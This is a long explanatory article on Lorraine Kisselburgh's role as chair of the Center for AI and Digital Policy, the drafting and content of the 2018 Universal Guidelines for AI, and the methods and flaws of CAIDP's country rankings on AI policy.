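# Lorraine Kisselburgh as Chair of the Center for AI and Digital Policy

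## Kisselburgh's career and her role on the CAIDP board

Lorraine Kisselburgh is a scholar of technology and society, long at Purdue University in Indiana, who has chaired the board of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). CAIDP is an independent non-profit research and education organisation in Washington, DC. It rates countries' AI policies, trains people to analyse them, and argues for AI rules that protect fundamental rights, democratic institutions and the rule of law, which it calls democratic values. The privacy lawyer Marc Rotenberg founded CAIDP in 2020 and is its executive director.

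The chair of a non-profit leads its board of directors, which oversees the organisation. At CAIDP the chair is a separate post from the president and the executive director, who do most of the work of running the organisation and speaking for it. Kisselburgh was chair in late 2023 and early 2024. Her title is inconsistent across CAIDP's own pages, so each mention of it needs a date.

### From college computing to privacy research

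Kisselburgh came to academic work after a long career in computing. Her biography on the website of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington privacy group, lists over 20 years as chief information officer for a large college. Her profile at CERIAS, Purdue's information security centre, includes work as a programmer and analyst in the 20 years, so she was probably chief information officer for only part of that time. She finished her doctorate at Purdue in 2008, with a dissertation on the social structure of privacy, and joined the university's communication department as an assistant professor.

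Her research continued to focus mainly on privacy. She studied the social networks of people with strong privacy concerns, how the meaning of privacy shifts with age and gender, and the effects of data mining and location tracking, on which she had published an essay in 2006. She also studied gender in scientific and engineering careers. Purdue's Council on the Status of Women gave her an award in 2004 for her efforts on behalf of women at the university.

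The part of this work closest to AI policy is a framework for improving the ethical reasoning of STEM researchers. She developed it with National Science Foundation funding, according to the speaker biographies in CAIDP's *Universal Guidelines for AI*. CERIAS lists a 2016 award from the National Academy of Engineering for an "exemplar" in engineering ethics. The profile doesn't name the work that won the award, but it was probably the framework.

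She moved into policy mostly through two organisations, EPIC and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), and worked with both in 2018. At EPIC she was scholar in residence and helped develop the Universal Guidelines for AI, a civil-society declaration of 12 principles for the design and use of AI. Rotenberg, who led EPIC then, also helped draft the guidelines, so the two had worked on the same project two years before CAIDP existed. At ACM, a society of computing professionals with nearly 100,000 members, she sat on the task force for the Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct and, according to EPIC, chaired a working group on Facebook and data privacy for the society's US policy committee.

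She then became the first chair of ACM's Technology Policy Council on 1 July 2019, according to CERIAS's *Kisselburgh Named Chair of ACM’s Technology Policy Council* (2019). Dataversity reported at the launch that ACM's existing policy committees in the United States and Europe, which gave governments technical advice through briefings, testimony and reports, would now work under the council. One of the council's first projects was a series of short bulletins on emerging technologies for policymakers and journalists, according to Clarkson University's *Clarkson Professor Jeanna Matthews Named to Newly Formed Global Technology Policy Council* (2019).

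ACM lists Kisselburgh as chair of its Technology Policy Council from 2019 to 2021 and past chair from 2021 to 2025. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *James Hendler Named Chair of ACM Technology Policy Council* (2021) announced her successor on 7 July 2021. ACM also lists her as a member of the bulletins committee from 2020 to 2023 and chair of the policy award committee in 2024 and 2025.

These dates matter because CAIDP's biography of her is out of date. In October 2023 CAIDP still described her as overseeing ACM's global policy work, more than two years after Hendler took over. The same text appears in AIWS's *Dr. Lorraine Kisselburgh*, which gives her ACM chairmanship as her current title, and both versions contain the same error, "University Guidelines" for "Universal Guidelines". CAIDP evidently reused an old biography without updating it. That is ordinary for a small non-profit, but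 it is a reason to be careful about using undated CAIDP pages to establish who held which post.

### How CAIDP began

CAIDP grew out of Rotenberg's exit from EPIC, which he had led since the 1990s. EPIC (2020) announced on 21 April 2020 that he was leaving. Anita Allen, who chaired EPIC's board, praised his work and wrote that "the time has come for new leadership", and the announcement gave no other reason. Alan Butler, the general counsel, took over for the interim. The announcement followed a public dispute with staff. The Benton Institute's *Employees say Marc Rotenberg put their health at risk* summarises a press report on the dispute. Rotenberg had taken a coronavirus test in March on his doctor's instructions and kept working beside colleagues for two days, and the result was positive. He acknowledged in a memo that he should have quarantined and told them. But several employees resigned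 around the same time, when they also learned that EPIC had funding difficulties, and others asked the board to change how the organisation was managed.

On 1 July 2020, ten weeks after the announcement, the Michael Dukakis Institute (2020), a Boston think tank under the former Massachusetts governor Michael Dukakis, said that Rotenberg would join it to launch and direct a "Center on Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy". The centre was to promote an alliance of democracies on digital governance and assess how individual countries handled AI. These assessments became CAIDP's best-known work. The centre released its first review, of 30 countries, on 12 December 2020. In the Michael Dukakis Institute's *CAIDP*, a review of that year, Rotenberg still signed as director of a centre "at Michael Dukakis Institute". Politico placed him there as late as March 2021, according to the Boston Global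 Forum's *Michael Dukakis Institute on Politico about Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

Kisselburgh had her own tie to this circle through the AI World Society (AIWS), a project Dukakis had co-founded. AIWS's *Dr. Lorraine Kisselburgh, a leader of Technology Policy of ACM* welcomed her to the board of its history of AI. The notice is undated, but it mentions ACM principles from 2020 and presents her as the council's chair, so it most likely dates from between 2020 and mid-2021, the period when CAIDP was still part of the institute.

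CAIDP became a separate corporation in 2021, according to Siviq's tax year 2024 data from its Form 990, the annual return that US charities file with the tax authorities. It received federal charitable status, which lets American donors deduct their gifts, on 20 December 2021, according to CAIDP's *About the Center for AI and Digital Policy*. Sources give two founding dates because the project began in 2020 and the legal entity was formed in 2021.

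CAIDP's stated aim is a society that is "more fair, more just, and more accountable", with technology that serves social inclusion. It promotes the Universal Guidelines, monitors whether governments carry out the AI principles they have accepted at the OECD and UNESCO, and supports new law, above all the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention. The convention is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. CAIDP takes sides on what the law should be, which makes its work different from what Kisselburgh did at ACM, whose council offers nonpartisan technical expertise.

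Foundations and individuals fund CAIDP. Its donor list includes Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Omidyar Network, the Heising-Simons Foundation and the Minderoo Foundation, along with the security expert Bruce Schneier and two board members, Ivan Fong and Len Kennedy. The list includes no AI companies, although two donors are anonymous, and it doesn't give amounts.

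Contributions to CAIDP rose from $114,726 in 2021 to $258,841 in 2022, $711,096 in 2023 and $900,260 in 2024, according to Siviq. The return also lists how much each large private donor gave beyond 2 per cent of total support, or about $40,000 over the four years. These excess amounts added up to $1.42 million of the $1.98 million total. A fairly small number of large gifts therefore paid for most of CAIDP's growth.

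CAIDP spent $552,163 in 2024 and had four employees. Its tax return lists exactly $140,406 each for the country report, the training clinic and advice to governments. CAIDP appears to have split a shared cost equally among the three, so the figures don't show which takes the most effort. It spent another $52,604 on a new office in Brussels.

### Who runs the organisation

CAIDP says its directors are responsible for its "governance and management" and choose a few outstanding trainees each year as fellows. According to the 2024 return, the directors reviewed the return itself, made changes and approved it by a recorded vote. They also reviewed job descriptions and proposed salaries, and found the salaries to be at or below market rate. Each year they sign a statement that they have read the conflict-of-interest policy in the bylaws and will comply with it.

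The staff do CAIDP's daily work. *Spring 2026 Research Group*, a CAIDP document, lists Merve Hickok as president and policy director, Rotenberg as executive director, Christabel Randolph as associate director and Grace Thomson as director of the AI Policy Clinic, the training programme. Hickok has testified to the US Congress. At CAIDP's spring conferences in 2023 and 2024, she gave the welcome and Rotenberg gave the closing remarks. Kisselburgh moderated the awards panel in 2023 and was the named CAIDP figure on the same panel in 2024. She was chair in 2024 but apparently not in 2023, so the title made little visible difference to her part in the event.

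Hickok and Rotenberg help manage CAIDP and also sit on the board that oversees them. The 2024 return lists 14 voting board members, 12 of them independent. It records no members or outside body with the power to elect directors, which usually means that a board fills its own vacancies. The directors in July 2026 included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Anu Bradford and Gabriela Ramos, formerly a senior UNESCO official. Russell was on the programme for a CAIDP award in 2023 and Bradford in 2024, so CAIDP seems to recruit directors from people it already admires.

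Kisselburgh's seat is unpaid. The 2024 return shows $79,000 for Hickok, $76,500 for Rotenberg and nothing for anyone else on the board. It lists Kisselburgh at three hours a week, but it lists every unpaid director at the same figure, so this is a standard estimate rather than a record of her time. Lucido's *Center for AI and Digital Policy*, a summary of the 2023 return, counts two paid and ten unpaid officers without naming them. If the paid officers were again Hickok and Rotenberg, Kisselburgh chaired the board without pay that year too.

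The chair's duties and length of term are harder to find out. CAIDP has bylaws, but its tax return lists its governance documents as "available upon request". Charity Navigator, a charity rating service, marks the organisation down on its page of governance checks, *Caidp*, for not posting its tax return on its website and having no policy on keeping records. These are modest failings, but it is not known whether Kisselburgh set the board's agenda or had more say over CAIDP's policy statements than any other director.

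### When she was chair

The evidence for her title is CAIDP's April 2023 conference programme, the speaker biographies from October 2023, the programme in CAIDP's *AI and Democratic Values Roundtable* from April 2024, the 2024 tax return, and the current board list.

| Date | Document | Kisselburgh | Hickok | Rotenberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April 2023 | CAIDP conference programme | Panel moderator, no title | Board chair | No title |
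| October 2023 | CAIDP speaker biographies | Chair | President and research director | Executive director and founder |
| 4 April 2024 | CAIDP roundtable programme | Chair | President | Executive director |
| Tax year 2024 | Form 990 data from Siviq | Director | President | Chair and executive director |
| July 2026 | CAIDP board list | Board member, no title | President | Board member; executive director on the staff list |

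Her term began between April and October 2023, probably when Hickok moved from chair to president. Weak evidence suggests this happened in the second half of that period. InfluenceWatch's *Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP)*, an outside profile that relies on pages accessed on 23 July 2023, calls Rotenberg "founder and president". If that was correct at the time, Hickok was not yet president in late July. But the profile mentions the title only in passing and could be wrong.

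The end of her term as chair is harder to date. The 2024 return lists Rotenberg as chair, but its board roster doesn't fit 2024 well. It includes Sushma Raman, whose time on the board CAIDP dates to 2025 and 2026, and omits Karine Caunes, whom CAIDP lists as a member until 2024. Whoever filled in the form seems to have used the board as it stood in 2025, when the return was due. If so, Rotenberg may have become chair only in 2025, and Kisselburgh may have served through the end of 2024 or beyond, rather than stepping down within months of the April 2024 event. A clerical error in his title is also possible, but less likely, because the directors reviewed and corrected the form before they voted.

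CAIDP's *Team* page still lists "Lorraine Kisselburgh, CAIDP Chair", but it cannot establish that she was chair in 2025, even though its entry for Rotenberg mentions a book from that year. The page also lists Wonki Min, who left the board in 2023, and describes another member's book as forthcoming "in 2022". CAIDP has updated some entries but not others, and Kisselburgh's still contains the old ACM biography.

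The documents show Kisselburgh as chair for about six months, from October 2023 to April 2024, but her term could have lasted up to two years or somewhat more. They don't give her start date, her end date or the reason for the change. It is also unclear who holds the post now. The July 2026 list names a president, a secretary and a treasurer but no chair. The post may be vacant, Rotenberg or Hickok may fill it without the title, or CAIDP may have left it off the page. Kisselburgh was still a director then.

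## The Universal Guidelines for AI and the case for rights-based rules

CAIDP's first listed goal is to promote the Universal Guidelines for AI. The guidelines fit on one page and are the shortest statement of the rights-based approach CAIDP now argues for.

### Drafting and release

Rotenberg, then EPIC's president, asked several groups, including EPIC's advisory board, to comment on a draft, according to EPIC's *Cynthia Dwork on AI Guidelines* (2018). The Public Voice, a non-profit that EPIC had established, published the final text on 23 October 2018. The wording had changed a good deal since a draft dated 9 October.

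Dwork, a computer scientist who advised EPIC, objected that fairness is hard to define for an algorithm because there is "no source of ground truth". The draft required that AI systems not reflect any bias, but the final version, The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), rules out only "unfair bias". EPIC wrote up her comments on 15 October, so they may have prompted the change. Dwork also suspected that transparency was a distraction. She cared more about why a system treats two similar people differently, and doubted that publishing the code would solve the problem. The transparency principle did not change.

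Late in the process, the drafters strengthened the text by adding a duty to evaluate a system before deploying it and by extending responsibility to institutions that fund AI. But they also dropped a rule in the Public Voice draft against using data beyond the purpose for which an institution collected it. This was a surprising cut for privacy advocates, because purpose limits are a basic part of data protection law.

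The guidelines were released in Brussels at a Public Voice event that coincided with the annual conference of privacy commissioners. EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* (2018) reported support from more than 150 experts and 40 non-governmental organisations from 30 countries. Supporters included the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the European consumer organisation BEUC and the former chess champion Garry Kasparov. Giovanni Buttarelli, the EU's data protection supervisor, endorsed the guidelines at the event. Kisselburgh and Rotenberg's *Next Steps on the U.S. AI Bill of Rights* (2021) put the totals at more than 300 experts and 60 organisations.

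These totals are approximate. CAIDP's list of the 2018 endorsers includes Kisselburgh, her ACM successor James Hendler and well-known critics of technology companies, such as Shoshana Zuboff. It also lists John Podesta twice and includes an organisation in Fiji whose name is a random string of characters, so nobody seems to have checked the sign-ups closely.

EPIC called the guidelines the first human rights framework for AI, and Kisselburgh and Rotenberg repeated the claim. The claim is debatable because the guidelines' reference list includes the Toronto Declaration, which human rights groups had issued in May 2018. That declaration, however, dealt mainly with discrimination by machine learning systems.

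Kisselburgh's own contribution is much less clear. In its biography of her, CAIDP says she "helped develop" the guidelines, but neither the draft nor the explanatory memorandum names its writers. She probably gave her fullest account on 5 October 2023, in a conversation with Hickok, scheduled for half an hour, about the origins of the guidelines. CAIDP does not appear to have published a recording or a summary.

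The 2021 article is the best substitute. She and Rotenberg wrote that they had worked with computer scientists and legal experts to set out basic rights and responsibilities for the use of AI. They added that their collaborators believed strongly that humans must remain responsible for the systems they create. The article uses "we" throughout, so her views can't be separated from his.

### The 12 principles

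| Group | Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | Transparency | People can learn the basis of an AI decision about them, including its factors and logic |
| Rights | Human determination | People can have a human make the final decision |
| Obligations | Identification | The public must know which institution is responsible for a system |
| Obligations | Fairness | Institutions must prevent unfair bias and impermissible discrimination |
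| Obligations | Assessment and accountability | Institutions must weigh a system's purpose, benefits and risks before deployment, and answer for its decisions |
| Obligations | Accuracy, reliability and validity | Institutions must ensure all three in a system's decisions |
| Obligations | Data quality | Institutions must establish where data comes from and ensure that it is good and relevant |
| Obligations | Public safety | Institutions must assess and control the risks of systems that direct physical devices |
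| Obligations | Cybersecurity | Institutions must secure systems against attack |
| Obligations | Termination | Institutions must shut down a system that humans can no longer control |
| Prohibitions | Secret profiling | No institution may run a secret profiling system |
| Prohibitions | Unitary scoring | No national government may keep a general-purpose score on its citizens or residents |

The explanatory memorandum narrows the right to a human determination. In it, the Public Voice accepted that nobody can have a human decide before every action of an autonomous vehicle. Where an automated system fails, the right means that a person must assess the outcome afterwards. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018), which EPIC sent to the National Science Foundation three days after the release, described this as a form of redress. Someone can lose a job, credit or affordable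 health insurance because of one wrong entry traded between data brokers, and human review gives that person a way to challenge it.

On this reading, a review begins only after someone recognises that the system has failed, and the guidelines contain no test for failure. The right is weak if the institution decides this, and much stronger if anyone affected can demand a review without first proving an error. Human review also isn't automatically fairer. When Rotenberg suggested to Dwork that the difficulty of defining fairness might be a reason to leave decisions to people, she replied that AI systems are little worse than what humans already do. The better argument for the right is that a person can answer questions about a decision and take responsibility for it.

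A unitary score is a single number that a government gives a person and uses for many unrelated purposes. The draft banned national governments from keeping any score on their citizens, including an ordinary tax-fraud rating, but the final version bans only general-purpose scores. The Public Voice was concerned that such a score fixes outcomes in advance across many areas of life, so that trouble in one area affects a person in all the others. It singled out governments because nothing restrains them the way competition and regulation might restrain a private score.

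As their example, Kisselburgh and Rotenberg described a system in China that gives people a social score, which can determine their jobs, housing and transport. In practice, China's social credit system has consisted mostly of separate blacklists and local pilot schemes, with no single national score for each person. The ban does not cover local schemes, because it applies only to national governments.

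The termination duty begins when "human control of the system is no longer possible". Kisselburgh and Rotenberg applied it to everything from power-grid controllers to semi-autonomous weapons, and EPIC also applied it to software that only supports human decisions. A late edit changed when an institution must act. The draft required it to terminate a system "if it will lose control", and so to act on a forecast. The final text requires it to act once control is lost, when it may no longer be able to. The assessment duty covers part of this gap because, according to the memorandum, a project should not go ahead if the evaluation finds substantial risks. EPIC also called for research into tools for detecting a loss of control.

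### An example: stopped benefits

Suppose a national welfare agency uses an AI system to check claims. The system stops a man's disability payments because a wage record shows he has a job, but the record belongs to someone else with the same name.

Under the transparency right, he could learn that the wage record decided his case. The identification duty would let him find out who was responsible, even if a contractor had built the software. The agency has probably breached its duties on accuracy and data quality, because it relied on a record without checking that it was his. He could then have an official make the final decision, since the system has failed and even the narrow reading of human determination covers him.

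The remaining principles concern the system more than his case. Before deployment, the agency should have estimated how often the software would stop payments by mistake. If the mistakes mostly affect an ethnic group in which many people share a few surnames, the fairness duty also applies. The agency may not keep a secret profile of him. It may keep a fraud score for use only in benefits, but the government may not turn that score into a general rating that it also uses to decide his housing and travel. If officials find they can no longer override the system or restart payments, the agency must switch it off.

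The guidelines leave out several things that would matter to a man with no income. They set no deadline for the review and don't require the agency to keep paying him in the meantime. They provide no compensation and no court or regulator to hear his complaint.

### Binding rights and voluntary codes

Those omissions are a practical reason to turn the principles into law. Kisselburgh and Rotenberg argued for this in November 2021, after President Biden's science advisers, Eric Lander and Alondra Nelson, had called for an AI bill of rights. They wrote that the many existing sets of AI ethics recommendations had "done little to curb unfair business practices or government surveillance ambitions". Under a voluntary code, an institution judges its own compliance, often when it gains from not complying, whereas a person with a legal right can ask a court or regulator to enforce it.

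They also made a political argument, writing that data "naturally favors centralization and control", so AI would probably concentrate power unless governments made careful rules against it. They advised the White House to choose a few clear principles and avoid qualifiers and loopholes. The guidelines themselves don't fully meet that standard, because the drafters added the qualifiers "unfair" and "general-purpose" in the last two weeks of drafting.

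Kisselburgh was not rejecting ethics codes. She had worked on ACM's code, and the guidelines are meant to be adopted in ethical standards as well as in law. She and Rotenberg held that AI policy may start with ethics but must go beyond it.

EPIC (2018) urged senators to write the guidelines into US law, but Congress has not done so. According to JURIST's *US Releases an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), the White House released its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as a white paper on 4 October 2022. The blueprint created no enforceable rights, so it was closer to the ethics recommendations that Kisselburgh and Rotenberg had criticised than to the law they wanted.

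### From the guidelines to international rules

CAIDP connects the guidelines to two voluntary international standards and two binding ones. The OECD AI Principles, which governments adopted in May 2019, were the first intergovernmental standard for AI. They are not legally binding, and the OECD revised them in May 2024 to deal with general-purpose and generative AI, according to *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation*. The 2021 UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI isn't binding either.

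EPIC (2019) had already asked NIST, the US standards agency, to carry out the OECD principles, which the United States had endorsed, and then to go further by adopting the guidelines. CAIDP similarly holds governments to standards they have already accepted, partly through the scores in its country index, while also promoting the guidelines.

CAIDP also says that national laws and international frameworks have adopted many of the 12 principles. The overlap is real, but it is weak evidence of influence because much of the content already existed elsewhere. The memorandum traces the transparency principle to older privacy laws. The principles could have had influence through the OECD, since Rotenberg served on its group of AI experts and the group's chair, Wonki Min, later joined CAIDP's board. The ban on social scoring is more likely than the transparency principle to have had direct influence.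 Kisselburgh and Rotenberg were "especially pleased" to see such bans in the UNESCO text and the proposed EU AI Act.

The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025. It is broader than the guidelines' ban because it covers companies as well as governments. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include those that public agencies use to decide who receives benefits, were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The man in the example could not yet rely on these duties even if he lived in the EU. He would have to use older data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions.

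The Council of Europe AI Convention is further from taking effect. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so four more parties must ratify, including at least three member states. A waiting period of at least three months then follows.

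The convention also lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, an issue CAIDP campaigned on during the negotiations. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles directly to companies. The EU will apply the principles through the AI Act, so postponing the Act's high-risk duties also postpones part of what the convention would require of companies in Europe.

### Gaps and objections

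For the guidelines' fifth anniversary in 2023, CAIDP held a competition for papers on what they had missed. The winners raised serious criticisms, though they were friendly critics. Several also signed the guidelines, and the two people who wrote the winning paper had both worked with CAIDP. Hickok, Rotenberg and Christabel Randolph were among the judges.

CAIDP gave first prize to Niharika Gujela and Jens Meijen, who proposed a "public good obligation" to cover AI's environmental and informational risks. None of the guidelines' principles mentions energy, water or emissions, and the memorandum limits the guidelines to systems that affect people's rights. An institution could include environmental damage among the risks it assesses before deployment, but the guidelines don't require it to. In its announcement of the event, CAIDP acknowledged that sustainability and gender equity had emerged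 as issues since 2018. The environmental problem was still unresolved in 2026, when UN secretary-general António Guterres launched an initiative on the environmental transparency of AI and called for "no more hidden costs", according to United Nations University.

Brian Zhou and Arik Karim, who tied for third place, called for an update to address generative AI. The guidelines fit this technology badly because the two rights concern decisions. They let a rejected loan applicant ask for the basis of the decision, but the victim of a fake video has no decision to question. The duties on data quality and assessment still apply to the companies that build generative models. Manipulation by chatbots is harder to cover, and it worries CAIDP's own staff. Randolph warned in 2024 about humanlike models that mimic and manipulate human behaviour (Rappler, 2024). The OECD revised its principles that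 year, but CAIDP still promotes the 2018 text of the guidelines.

Heramb Podar, who shared third place, called existential risk (human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation could not recover) the guidelines' "blind spot". CAIDP's best reply is the termination duty, which addresses loss of control directly and was in the text years before the public debate over ChatGPT. But that duty begins late, and the memorandum says the assessment duty requires institutions to assess a system before and during deployment. A dangerous model could do harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally, and the guidelines have no specific rule for that stage.

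Stuart Russell's seat on CAIDP's board is another partial answer. He has argued for years that advanced AI could escape human control, so the organisation evidently takes the problem seriously, but his presence doesn't change the text of the guidelines.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) offers a better defence by distinguishing a sudden catastrophe from one that builds up through many smaller, connected disruptions. Rules on accountability, profiling and security could plausibly reduce the gradual kind. They would do much less against a sudden loss of control over a very capable system, so Podar's criticism holds there.

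The other common objection is that rights-based rules slow innovation. Evaluations, explanations and human reviews take time and money, which small companies can afford less easily than large ones. EPIC partly accepted this in 2018, when it told the National Science Foundation that ethically developed systems "can and should cost more" and therefore deserved public investment. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen claimed that the convention offers a common approach to "reliable and innovative" AI, Eunews reported, but this was a political statement made without evidence.

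A stronger reply is that the guidelines are limited in scope. Most of the duties would apply to a system that can stop someone's income, but few would apply to software that predicts demand for spare parts. Human review could still cancel much of the saving that led a welfare agency to automate. The EU's postponement shows that lawmakers take the burden on companies seriously, but it is weak evidence that the duties cost too much, because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were also late.

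## How CAIDP rates countries and trains policy researchers

The CAIDP Index rates how far governments follow rights-based principles of this kind. CAIDP presented the sixth and newest edition in Washington on 9 April 2026. It covers 90 countries in 1,739 pages, according to *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (Rotenberg, 2026), slides for a business school talk in Toronto that May. CAIDP writes a report on each country and answers 12 questions about it. The answers produce a score, which places the country in one of five tiers.

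Kisselburgh worked on the first edition of CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020), which lists her in a volunteer research team of 23 but doesn't show which countries she covered. Seven of the 23, including her and Hickok, later joined CAIDP's board. Four of those seven are still directors on another 2026 version of the board list, which names Almudena Arpón de Mendívil as chair. The July version doesn't name a chair.

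### From country report to tier

For the first edition, team members presented draft country reports at weekly meetings and revised them by email. Rotenberg said in 2021 that 25 outside reviewers had also commented. The 2026 edition had 1,483 contributors, with April Yoder as editor-in-chief. That is about 16 contributors per country and little more than one page per contributor, so most probably researched a passage instead of writing a whole report.

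In his slides, Rotenberg describes the evidence as primary documents, legal texts and official government actions. The first edition used a broader range of sources. To judge whether a country was carrying out the OECD AI Principles, the team began with the OECD's tracking and then looked at government documents, news articles and reports by campaign groups. On human rights, it deferred to Freedom House, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International.

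The team answered each question with yes, partly or no. These are the 2020 answers for the United States and Canada:

| | Question in 2020 | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has it endorsed the OECD AI Principles? | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Is it implementing them? | Partly | Partly |
| 3 | Has it endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights? | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Is it implementing the declaration? | Yes | Yes |
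| 5 | Can the public take a meaningful part in AI policy? | Partly | Yes |
| 6 | Are policy documents readily available? | Yes | Partly |
| 7 | Is there independent oversight of AI? | Partly | Yes |
| 8 | Does national policy include goals such as fairness and accountability? | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | Is there a legal right to algorithmic transparency? | Partly | Partly |
| 10 | Has it supported the Universal Guidelines for AI? | Partly | Partly |
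| 11 | Has it supported the Social Contract for the Age of AI? | No | Partly |
| 12 | Did its privacy regulator sponsor two international resolutions on AI? | No | Yes |
| | **Score and tier** | **7.5, Tier III** | **9.5, Tier II** |

Each "yes" counts for one point, each "partly" for half a point and each "no" for zero. This rule reproduces 28 of the 30 scores that CAIDP published in 2020.

The 2026 edition still has 12 metrics, but CAIDP has replaced two of them. Question 10 now covers endorsement of the Council of Europe AI Convention, and question 11 covers implementation of the UNESCO recommendation. The change was an improvement because the old questions tested support for two documents from CAIDP's own circle, the Universal Guidelines and a manifesto from the Boston Global Forum, which governments had no formal way to endorse. On Rotenberg's slide, metric 8 repeats the metric on public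 participation, probably by mistake, since the list otherwise follows the old order.

In 2020 the tiers followed the scores. Germany was alone in Tier I with 10.5. Tier II ran from 8.5 to 9.5, Tier III from 6.0 to 7.5, and Tier IV from 5.0 to 5.5. The three countries below 5.0 were in Tier V. Germany's score was the highest possible in practice, since CAIDP gave no country a yes on questions 2, 10 or 11.

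The 2026 edition may have an extra rule, since Rotenberg says countries that exclude civil society cannot reach Tier I. The point total alone wouldn't guarantee that, because a country could lose the whole point for participation and still score 11. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom both got a "no" on participation in 2020 and are in Tier I now, so CAIDP must think they have improved.

### Why the United States scored 7.5, and what happened next

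The 2020 country report suggests the reasons for most of CAIDP's answers about the United States. Federal agencies had asked for public comment on AI rules, but the National Security Commission on AI had tried to keep its deliberations secret until a court ordered it to open its records and meetings. That fits the answer of "partly" on participation. The country had no federal privacy agency, and the Federal Trade Commission had not acted on several complaints about commercial AI, which fits the answer of "partly" on oversight. On human rights, CAIDP cited a Freedom House score of 86 out of 100 and answered "yes."

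Canada finished two points ahead. It scored half a point higher on each of participation, oversight and the Social Contract, and half a point lower on access to documents. The other point came from question 12, because Canada's privacy regulator had sponsored the two resolutions at an international conference of privacy regulators.

The American rating then rose and fell. The press release for the second edition, in the Social Science Research Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values Index* (2022), reported that the United States was making progress. In 2026 CAIDP downgraded it to Tier III, where it had started. Rotenberg's reasons included the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI and the Trump administration's withdrawal from international commitments. *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford, 2026) suggested that state laws may have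 kept the country in the middle of the ranking. The explanations are compatible, since these laws could have limited the damage from federal policy.

Canada rose from Tier II to the top group by the second edition and is in Tier I in 2026. Its rise was partly due to a change in CAIDP's marking. In 2020, CAIDP said that no country had fully implemented the OECD principles. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* (2023) then gave top marks on that question to Canada, France, Japan and Korea, as the countries "central to the development and implementation" of the principles. However, a country can help write principles without following them at home. Canada's main AI bill has since failed in Parliament, and Rotenberg acknowledged that the country's high rank reflects existing strengths, such as privacy law, rather than comprehensive AI legislation.

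### Results in 2026

Tier I consists of Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. France and Germany are in Tier II with other European democracies. Russia, China and India are in Tier IV along with many Middle Eastern countries. Rotenberg's slides list no countries in Tier V.

Korea is not in the top group, although CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) put it among the five leaders a year earlier. The slides don't explain the drop, which is odd because they list Korea's AI law among the year's major legislation.

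The main finding is that governments increasingly agree on principles for AI while competing harder for national control of it. Rotenberg called the progress "real but fragile" and said the American retreat had left a vacuum. He also pointed to new AI laws in China, Japan, Korea, Peru and Vietnam. These laws are weak evidence of progress on democratic values, since he himself describes the Chinese one as state control and the Vietnamese one as state-directed AI.

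Comparing editions takes some care because the index grew from 30 countries to 50 in the second edition, 75 in the third and 80 in the fourth, and its questions changed. CAIDP also used to name editions after the year they covered, so the "2022" index came out in 2023. In 2025 it switched to the year of publication.

### Problems with the scores

CAIDP has recognised from the start that a government can sign a principle and ignore it. "Endorsement is easy to measure; implementation, not so much," Rotenberg wrote in the preface to CAIDP's first edition. He hoped separate questions would draw attention to the gap and help close it. Readers can see the gap in the individual answers.

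A country can earn as many points for a signature as for years of enforcement, and the total score doesn't show the difference. China scored 5.0 in 2020. Three of those points came from endorsing the OECD principles, endorsing the human rights declaration and including the right goals in its national policy. In 2026, four of the 12 metrics concern endorsements, so if the old points still apply, a government could earn a third of the maximum by signing or backing documents. It could also keep those points after losing interest. In his slides, Rotenberg counts the United States as a signatory of the Council of Europe convention but also says it has withdrawn from engagement with the treaty.

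Giving every question equal weight causes further problems. Chatham House (2023) criticised equal weighting in a different index, by the consultancy Oxford Insights, which counted having an AI strategy as much as a country's rate of internet use. CAIDP's first edition has a worse example, in which Saudi Arabia scored 6.0 and Taiwan 5.5, placing Saudi Arabia a tier higher. Taiwan did better on human rights but lost a full point because it had not endorsed the OECD principles, and it would have finished ahead without that question. The main routes to endorsement are membership of the OECD or the G20. Taiwan belongs to neither, and its diplomatic isolation makes other routes difficult.

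Some questions hardly affected the ranking because almost every country got the same answer. Of the 30 countries, 29 got a "yes" for endorsing the human rights declaration, and 29 got a "partly" for implementing the OECD principles. The ranking depended mostly on the remaining questions, including the one on privacy resolutions, where six countries got a full point and 21 got nothing.

Some of those questions also require considerable judgement. Rotenberg describes the index as relying on "objective, verifiable actions", which is fair for a treaty signature but much less so for "meaningful" public participation. Saudi Arabia got a "yes" on participation in 2020, while Taiwan, well known for its online public consultations, got a "partly". The usual check is to have two people score the same country separately and count how often they agree, but nobody seems to have published such a test for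 the index.

The first edition's scoring errors suggest that it needed more checking. By CAIDP's own answers, Italy should have scored 9.5 instead of 9.0, and Russia 6.0 instead of 5.0, which would have put Russia in Tier III instead of Tier IV. Poland and Turkey each have one score in the grid and a different one in the ranking. The team put the edition together in a few months, so the errors are understandable, and they don't show that later editions are equally careless.

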